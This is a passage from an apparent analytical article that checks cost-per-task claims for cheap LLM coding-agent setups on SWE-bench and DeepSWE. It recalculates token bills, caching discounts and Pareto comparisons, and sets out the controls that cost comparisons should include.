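| Five critic votes, three comparison votes | 76.4% | $1.247 |
| Five critic votes, five comparison votes | 76.1% | $1.366 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking, quoted | 76.4% | $1.05 |

The $0.112 for one attempt is an eighth of $0.899. It is close to the 10 cents or so that Vals AI paid per task in its own run of nano. With five critic votes and three comparison votes, the system costs about 11 times as much as one attempt and 19% more than the figure for Opus. The table of critic settings that contains the headline 76.4% used five comparison votes, and at $1.366 that version costs 30% more than Opus. (The score beside it here is slightly lower because the cost analysis averages over subsets of the saved votes.)

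Sunkaraneni and colleagues call the comparison uncontrolled and don't claim a saving over Opus.

A reader can check the modeled costs, because the appendix gives the tokens used per task. The eight attempts together used 15.1 million input tokens and 401,000 output tokens. The judging, with five critic votes and three comparison votes, used 176,000 and 273,000. OpenAI's current prices are the same as at the model's launch in March 2026, which Willison (2026) recorded in a blog post two months before the preprint appeared. At those prices, the costs per task are:

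| | No cache discount | All input at the cached price | Preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight attempts | $3.521 | $0.803 | $0.899 |
| Judging | $0.376 | $0.344 | $0.348 |
| Total | $3.897 | $1.147 | $1.247 |

The preprint's figure for the attempts lies between the two extremes and is right only if about 96% of their input came from the cache. That share is plausible, since 97% of the input in the invented attempt is repeated text, but it is slightly higher than the 92% to 94% that Arjmandi measured for GPT-5.5. At 92.4%, the full system would cost $1.36 instead of $1.25.

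A step's share of tokens can be a misleading guide to its share of the cost. Sunkaraneni and colleagues report that judging uses only 2.8% of the tokens, but it accounts for 28% of the cost. This is because most of the agent's tokens are cached input at $0.02 per million, while most of the judge's are output at $1.25 per million.

The cost table seems to count one comparison call per vote, although according to the method section the system compares every pair of patches in both orders, which takes two. Eight patches form 28 pairs, so a single vote per pair would take 56 calls, but the table lists 26. A few missing or empty patches could explain why it lists 26 instead of 28, but not instead of 56. The best three patches form three pairs, and the table lists nine calls for three votes on each pair, when using both orders would take 18.

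The preprint does not explain this. If the costs leave out the second order, the setting with one comparison vote would cost about $1.04 instead of $0.97, almost the same as Opus. The version with five critic votes and three comparison votes would cost about $1.43. The saved votes could also have been divided between the two orders, in which case the costs may be complete.

### The Haiku preprint: $0.273 against an estimate

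Ghanta and Paladugu report the total bill for each run, which they divide by 500 tasks. The costs therefore include unsolved tasks, both Haiku runs and the advisers:

| Setup | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Haiku | 64.6% | $0.116 |
| Haiku with consultation | 66.6% | $0.157 |
| Either run, chosen by the hidden tests | 74.6% | $0.273 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4% | $0.72 (estimated) |

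The claimed saving of 62% comes from the last two rows. The 74.6% is an oracle figure, so its $0.273 covers generating two patches but not choosing between them. In the nano preprint, comparing every pair of patches costs 7 to 96 cents per task, depending on the number of votes, though choosing between only two would cost less. The setup a developer could use as described is the single run with consultation, which scores 66.6% at $0.157. It costs 78% less than the estimate for Opus but solves 39 fewer tasks.

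Ghanta and Paladugu estimated the $0.72 for Opus from the leaderboard's median token use and the official prices, and they call the comparison "indicative rather than definitive". Comparing this median-based estimate with Haiku's average is doubtful, because a few very long runs raise an average but hardly affect a median. Opus's true average cost may well be higher than $0.72, which would make the saving larger.

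The Haiku costs have problems of their own. The preprint lists the input and output tokens that Anthropic billed for, so a reader can recalculate the price:

| | Plain Haiku | Haiku with consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 28.4 million | 26.1 million |
| Output tokens | 9.8 million | 8.7 million |
| List price, no cache discount | $77.40 | $69.60 |
| Price with 85% off the input | $53.26 | $47.42 |
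| Anthropic bill in the preprint | $57.76 | $69.58 |

Ghanta and Paladugu write that about 90% of the input came from the cache and that this cut input cost by about 85%. The plain run's bill is roughly consistent with that, though it implies a discount closer to 70%. The consultation run's bill is within two cents of the full list price, as if nothing had been cached. That run used fewer tokens than the plain run, but its Anthropic bill was 20% higher.

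Waiting for advice could explain a higher bill, but not why the bill matches the undiscounted price so closely. The average consultation took 293 seconds, and the cheaper kind of cache write lasts only 300 seconds. When a consultation took longer than that, Haiku's stored history would have expired, and the next call would have included a charge for storing it again. The preprint describes the amounts as billed, but the whole column may have been calculated, because the OpenAI and Google amounts also equal the rounded token counts times the list prices.

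If the discount described in the text did apply to the consultation run, the run cost less than the preprint reports. With 85% off the input, it would have cost about 11 cents per task including the advisers, so the error would make the preprint's method look more expensive than it was.

The input token count raises a larger doubt. The 28.4 million input tokens reported for the plain run, spread over 44,048 steps, average about 645 per step. An agent resends its whole history at every step, and in the invented attempt the average input is 37,000 tokens. Nano used about 1.9 million input tokens per attempt, while the Haiku figures imply only 57,000 per task.

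The reported token counts and bill can't both be right, whether or not the input count includes cached tokens. If it includes them, it is far too small for an agent that averaged 66 steps per task. It likely leaves them out, as Anthropic's own input count does, but then all 28.4 million tokens would be uncached, and the bill would be at least $77.40 plus the cost of the cached tokens. The reported bill is only $57.76. It is also unclear whether the bill covers all of the roughly 660 runs that the step counts imply.

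Independent figures suggest that the true cost is higher. At Vals AI's prices, one run of Haiku costs about 37 cents per task, more than three times the 11.6 cents in the preprint, and Opus costs $1.05. Two Haiku runs at that price, plus 1.8 cents for the advisers, would cost about 76 cents, a saving of 28% over Opus instead of 62%. This is only a rough check because Vals AI used a different harness and settings. The logs listed in Ghanta and Paladugu's repository should allow a much better check, since the logs are supposed to record each category of tokens separately.

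The advisers' reported cost may also be incomplete. GPT-5.2 Codex produced about 630 output tokens per successful consultation and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about 475, which is little text for a wait of nearly five minutes. Slow servers could explain this, or the counts may not include all the hidden reasoning. The consultation server also merges the two answers before passing them to Haiku. If a language model does the merging, its calls belong in the total, but the cost table has no line for them. Even if the advisers cost several times the reported $9.00, the combined cost would rise by only a few cents per task.

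### The DeepSWE dispute

Leaderboard costs can have the same problems as preprint costs. The first version of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark from the company Datacurve, listed DeepSeek V4 Pro with a score of 8% and an average cost of $4.22. A critic on GitHub put the cost at about $0.86 per task, roughly a fifth as much. The critic also challenged the model's solve rate but later retracted those findings. The retraction does not settle the disagreement about cost, which depends on tokens and prices, not on which patches passed.

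Readers cannot tell from the leaderboard which calls and tokens the reported cost includes, because the table gives output tokens but no input or cached tokens. Output tokens alone are a poor guide to cost. The average cost of GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting rose from $4.38 in the first version to $5.65 in *DeepSWE v1.1*, although it produced 71,000 output tokens in both. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced 46% more output in the new version and cost slightly less. The announcement of version 1.1 does not explain how Datacurve calculates costs, and its table of eight models does not include DeepSeek V4 Pro.

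A mistake with cached tokens could produce a gap of this size. Charging full price for all the input in the invented Haiku attempt raises its cost sixfold, and Arjmandi's double counting had a similar effect. The two sides may also have used different prices. The unofficial *DeepSWE Benchmark Report* lowered its listed cost for another model, MiMo V2.5 Pro, after the model's developer cut prices permanently. A cost figure should come with the date and provider of the prices used, so readers can tell a price cut from a counting error.

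Together AI's later test, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 vs GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE* (2026), reports an even lower cost for DeepSeek, 24 cents per attempt, with a score of 62.8%. Together AI sells access to such models, and it tested an August release of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its figure doesn't show which side was right about the earlier release's cost.

Together AI also recommends running DeepSeek first and switching to GPT-5.6 Sol "when the tests fail". It reports that this solves 83.0% of the tasks at $3.35 each, compared with 72.7% at $8.37 for Sol alone. The cost matches a simple calculation in which every task pays for DeepSeek and the 37.2% that DeepSeek fails also pay for Sol:

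$0.24 + 0.372 × $8.37 = $3.35

The calculation works only if the system can learn, at no cost, exactly which of DeepSeek's patches fail the benchmark's tests. A developer with an open bug would have to pay for some other check, which would sometimes lead them to accept a wrong patch or pay for Sol when DeepSeek had already solved the task.

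## Comparing the two at equal cost

A comparison can be unfair even when it includes every cost of both systems. The authors may have priced the frontier model at an expensive setting, or overlooked a simpler system that would beat both. A convincing preprint reports what each system solves for the same money, and what other systems could solve for that amount.

### Score against cost

Researchers usually plot each system's score against its cost per task. One system dominates another if it scores at least as high, costs no more, and is better on at least one of the two measures. The systems that no other system dominates form the Pareto frontier. (Here "frontier" means the edge of the plotted points, not a frontier model.) The choice between two systems on that frontier depends on how much an extra solved task is worth.

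A tie between two systems matters little if a third scores higher and costs less. GPT-5.6 Luna scores 93.0% at about 4 cents per task on Vals AI's list, beating both the nano system and Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking, which each cost more than a dollar per task. Luna is newer, and its training data may have included more of the solutions, but a buyer in late 2026 would have little reason to choose either of the other two.

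HAL, the Princeton leaderboard, makes this kind of plot for its 50-task *SWE-bench Verified Mini*. It records the total price of all model calls for the 50 tasks, without the discount for cached tokens, and lets readers enter other token prices to recalculate the costs. These four entries show that a small model can be the better or the worse buy:

| Entry | Score | Cost of 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
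| Claude Haiku 4.5, high reasoning | 44% | $65 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42% | $478 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high reasoning | 40% | $96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% | $148 |

The first Haiku entry dominates the Opus entry, and the Sonnet entry dominates the second Haiku entry. HAL's list covers two harnesses, and other runs of Opus 4.1 scored higher at greater cost, so these pairs don't establish a general ranking of the models. The costs are also uncertain. The last row averages two runs that both scored 24% but cost $87 and $209, and nearly all the other entries come from a single run.

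HAL marks only three of its 33 entries as Pareto optimal, fewer than the simple definition would give. For example, no entry dominates GPT-5, which solved 46% of the tasks for $163, but HAL leaves it out, probably because a mix of two other systems would do better. Sending a random quarter of the tasks to the best Sonnet 4.5 entry (72% for $464) and the rest to the best Haiku entry should solve about 51% for $165.

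A single point also hides how the limits on each attempt affect the score. In August 2025, the SWE-bench team drew a curve for each model, with one point per step limit, using the same harness and overall limits for all of them. GPT-5 gained little after 30 steps, while Claude Sonnet 4 kept improving until about 100. GPT-5 mini leveled off about five points below GPT-5, at less than a fifth of the cost. Readers can use curves like these to compare two models at any budget.

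### Cost per solved task

Cost per task spreads the bill over all the tasks, while cost per solved task spreads it over only the solved ones. The two measures can rank systems differently, as in this invented example with 100 tasks:

| System | Solved | Total cost | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | $20 | $0.20 | $0.67 |
| B | 75 | $40 | $0.40 | $0.53 |
| C | 5 | $1 | $0.01 | $0.20 |

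A is cheaper than B per task, but B is cheaper per solved task because so much of A's cost goes to tasks it fails. C looks cheapest per solved task but leaves 95 tasks unsolved. If a developer fixes every unsolved task at $50 each, the total cost is $3,520 with A, $1,290 with B and $4,751 with C.

The cost of each additional solved task is often more useful than either setup's average cost per solved task. Moving from A to B costs $20 more and solves 45 more tasks, or 44 cents per additional task. In real systems, the additional tasks can cost far more than the average one. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested three small open-weight models in six harnesses on 100 Verified tasks. With the model Qwen3-Coder-Next, the Agentless harness used about 0.1 million tokens per solved task and the OpenHands harness used 15.6 million. Agentless solved 39 tasks and OpenHands solved 63,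 so the 24 additional tasks took about 41 million tokens each.

In the Haiku preprint, Haiku solved ten more tasks with consultation than without it. Those extra tasks cost about $21, or about $2 each, while the tasks that plain Haiku solved cost an average of 18 cents each.

### Expensive failures

Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Effi*, designed a score that rewards solving tasks with fewer resources. They set a budget per task and plot the share of tasks solved against the amount used, up to that budget. The score is the area under the curve, scaled so that solving every task without using any of the budget would give 100%. A task solved with a fifth of the budget therefore earns 80% of the credit, and an unsolved task earns none. They calculate separate scores for tokens (up to 2 million), money ($1), processor time for running commands and tests (30 minutes), and model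 time (30 minutes).

In a test of five harnesses with three older models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B) on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the average failure used more tokens than the average success in 14 of the 15 combinations. SWE-agent with GPT-4o-mini averaged 8.9 million tokens per failure and 1.9 million per success, and it failed on 90% of the tasks. The SWE-bench team says that agents in its own harness also "succeed fast, but fail slowly".

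A weak model therefore has two disadvantages, since it fails more often and each failure tends to cost more than a success. A dollar limit can make the problem worse for cheap models. SWE-agent made 181 calls per task with GPT-4o-mini and 36 with Qwen3-32B, a difference Fan and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o-mini's low price. Agentless avoids most of the problem by following a fixed series of steps. With GPT-4o-mini, its failures used 58,000 tokens and its successes used 54,000.

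A system that uses few tokens can still be slow. Agentless with Qwen3-32B solved the most tasks (48%) and had the highest token score, at 46.7%. But it generates and runs many tests, which took an average of 728 seconds of processor time per task, so it scored only 30.3% for processor time. AutoCodeRover with the same model solved 38% of the tasks, took 35 seconds per task and scored 37.9% for processor time. With only 50 tasks, the 10-point difference in tasks solved could be chance, but Agentless used about 20 times as much processor time.

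### Controls on the same budget

If a cheap setup costs a dollar per task, its authors should test the other obvious ways to spend that dollar:

| Control | Question it answers | Haiku preprint | Nano preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model simply retried | Do the added parts beat extra attempts? | Missing | Included |
| Mid-priced model, run once | Would a simpler system do as well? | Missing | Missing |
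| Comparison model at lower reasoning effort | Does the frontier model have a cheaper setting? | Missing | Missing |
| Same harness and limits | Is the difference due to the model? | Missing | Quoted scores |
| Same caching and price date | Is the difference due to billing? | Opus cost estimated | Uncontrolled |

Sunkaraneni and colleagues include the first control, since they also report results for random and simple selection from the same eight attempts. The money spent on judging could have bought about three more attempts, but even eight more attempts barely raised the oracle score.

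GPT-5.4 mini, from the same family, is a natural mid-priced control for the nano system. CAISI (2026) lists its prices at nearly four times nano's, so one attempt as long as a nano attempt would cost about 42 cents, a third of the price of the full nano system. CAISI measured mini at 73% on Verified at very high reasoning effort, which probably makes attempts longer and more expensive. CAISI also says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'. The nano system's lead of about three points is within the margin of error, so only a direct test could show whether the elaborate setup is worth the extra money.

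The Haiku preprint faces an even more awkward comparison with its own adviser, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, running alone. Gemini cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, less than Haiku, and later scored 75.8% on its own in the SWE-bench team's run. Ghanta and Paladugu did not test it alone. They acknowledge that running Opus with Haiku's limits and thinking budget would have helped separate the effect of extra computation from that of the model.

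Authors need to measure the effect of reasoning effort, because lowering it does not always save money. On HAL's list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $464 with high reasoning and $506 without it. The choice of harness matters even more. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 63 tasks in OpenHands but only 19 in AutoCodeRover.

*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) trains an agent to decide when to consult a stronger model. Besides running the cheap model alone, it includes a control in which the cheap model receives advice at random moments, as often as the trained agent consults the stronger model. The same control would suit the Haiku preprint. If random advice helped just as much, the benefit would come from access to the stronger model, not from the timing of the advice.

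Caching can reverse a cost comparison. CAISI lists DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, at $1.74 per million uncached input tokens and 1.45 cents per million cached ones. GPT-5.4 mini costs $0.75 uncached and 7.5 cents cached. At these prices, the hypothetical 65-step attempt described at the beginning costs 22 cents with DeepSeek and 31 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. Without caching, it costs $4.25 with DeepSeek and $1.89 with GPT-5.4 mini. A leaderboard that ignores caching, as HAL does, would make DeepSeek look more than twice as expensive as GPT-5.4 mini, when with caching it is about 30% cheaper.

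The date of the prices matters for the same reason. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% three weeks after its launch. If a comparison model's price fell that much, a setup that had been 62% cheaper would cost almost twice as much as the model.

### Independent cost comparisons

CAISI, the US government's evaluator, has twice compared the cost of DeepSeek's models with that of American ones, with opposite results. In September 2025, it found that one US model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. In May 2026, it found that the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

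The 2026 comparison counts only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out failed attempts, which are often the most expensive. Only one of the seven benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, tests bug fixing. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini for the comparison because it was similar to DeepSeek in ability and price, so the result doesn't show that DeepSeek matches a frontier model for less. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs into other languages, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

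Zhao and colleagues compared their small models with two frontier models of 2025 on the same 100 tasks. With the OpenHands harness, GPT-5 solved 70 tasks with an estimated 1.0 million tokens per solved task, and Claude 4 Sonnet solved 68 with 2.8 million. Of the 18 combinations of small model and harness, 13 used more tokens per solved task than either frontier model, and all 13 solved fewer tasks. These combinations may still have cost less, because a small model's tokens are usually cheaper.

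Newer results favor cheap models more clearly. According to Axios, DeepSeek's V4 Flash performs close to Claude Opus 4.8 on complex coding tests, and output that costs $25 from Opus costs about 28 cents from V4 Flash. Closed models have become cheap too. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* (2026) reports that V4 Flash cost 3 cents per task on a general test by the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 5 cents for GPT-5.6 Luna. For coding alone, Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* reports scores, cost, token use and running time, based on three attempts at each of 322 tasks.

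Companies that sell mixed setups also report savings. According to Anthropic's *The advisor strategy*, Claude Sonnet with Opus as an adviser scored 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. By contrast, consultation in the Haiku preprint raised the score by 2.0 points and the cost by 36%. GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* reports that its mixed-model workflows matched or beat Claude Opus 5 at a lower estimated cost. Both companies tested their own products, so their claims need the same controls as a preprint's.

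### Waiting time and hosting

Running attempts in parallel saves time but not money. Fan and colleagues estimated from 515,041 calls to GPT-4o-mini that each call takes about 1.5 seconds, plus 5 seconds per thousand output tokens and 0.04 seconds per thousand input tokens. By this formula, the invented 65-step attempt takes about five minutes. Eight such attempts would take about 40 minutes one after another, or about five minutes if they ran at the same time.

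When attempts run in parallel, the wait depends on the slowest one, which is often one that fails. Judging adds time, although Sunkaraneni and colleagues note that many judging calls can also run in parallel. Consultation is harder to speed up because the agent needs the answer before it can continue. It raised Haiku's average time per task from about nine minutes to almost 14.

A team that self-hosts an open-weight model pays for machine time instead of tokens. The cost per task is the machine's hourly price divided by the number of tasks it completes in an hour. Suppose a machine costs $3 an hour and can complete 20 tasks an hour. Each task costs 15 cents if the machine is always busy, but $1.50 if the team has only two tasks an hour. A commercial provider can keep its machines busier by serving many customers, so self-hosting tends to save money only with steady use.

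Cost claims sometimes leave out the cost of running the smaller model. In *Delegent* (2026), the frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol directs the work and passes easy jobs, such as finding code and running tests, to the small open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-6.1 Sol's charges on the DeepSWE benchmark fell to a third, with no loss in solved tasks. But *Delegent* counts only those charges as cost, so the full saving depends on what it costs to run Qwen3.8-27B.

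### When a cheap setup makes sense

Falling prices help setups that make many calls, because a price cut applies to each call. If nano became 80% cheaper, the full system with eight attempts and judging would cost about 25 cents per task. The same selection method could run on a newer small model, but how well it worked would depend on how well that model judges patches.

Some organizations can't send their code to an outside company. Zhao and colleagues give confidentiality as a main reason for self-hosting, and they ran all three of their models on a single Nvidia H100 processor. These organizations need to know which local setup solves the most tasks on hardware they can afford, even if a hosted frontier model would be cheaper per task. The Haiku setup suits them poorly because it uses Anthropic's model and also sends the problem and the agent's plan to OpenAI and Google, an exposure that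 Ghanta and Paladugu warn about.

Repeated cheap attempts are most attractive when a program can reliably check the answer. A developer speeding up a calculation without changing its results can run each version and compare the output and the time, but bug reports rarely come with an equally good test.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured the benefit of such a check on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. The first attempt solved 59.5% of 598 puzzles. Choosing among five attempts raised this to 99.0%, whether the choice was made by a language model or a simple plan-checking program. The language-model version used 113.7 million tokens in total, while generating the five attempts and checking them with the program used 18.1 million. Stopping at the first plan that passed the program's check would have reduced the 18.1 million to 6.1 million.
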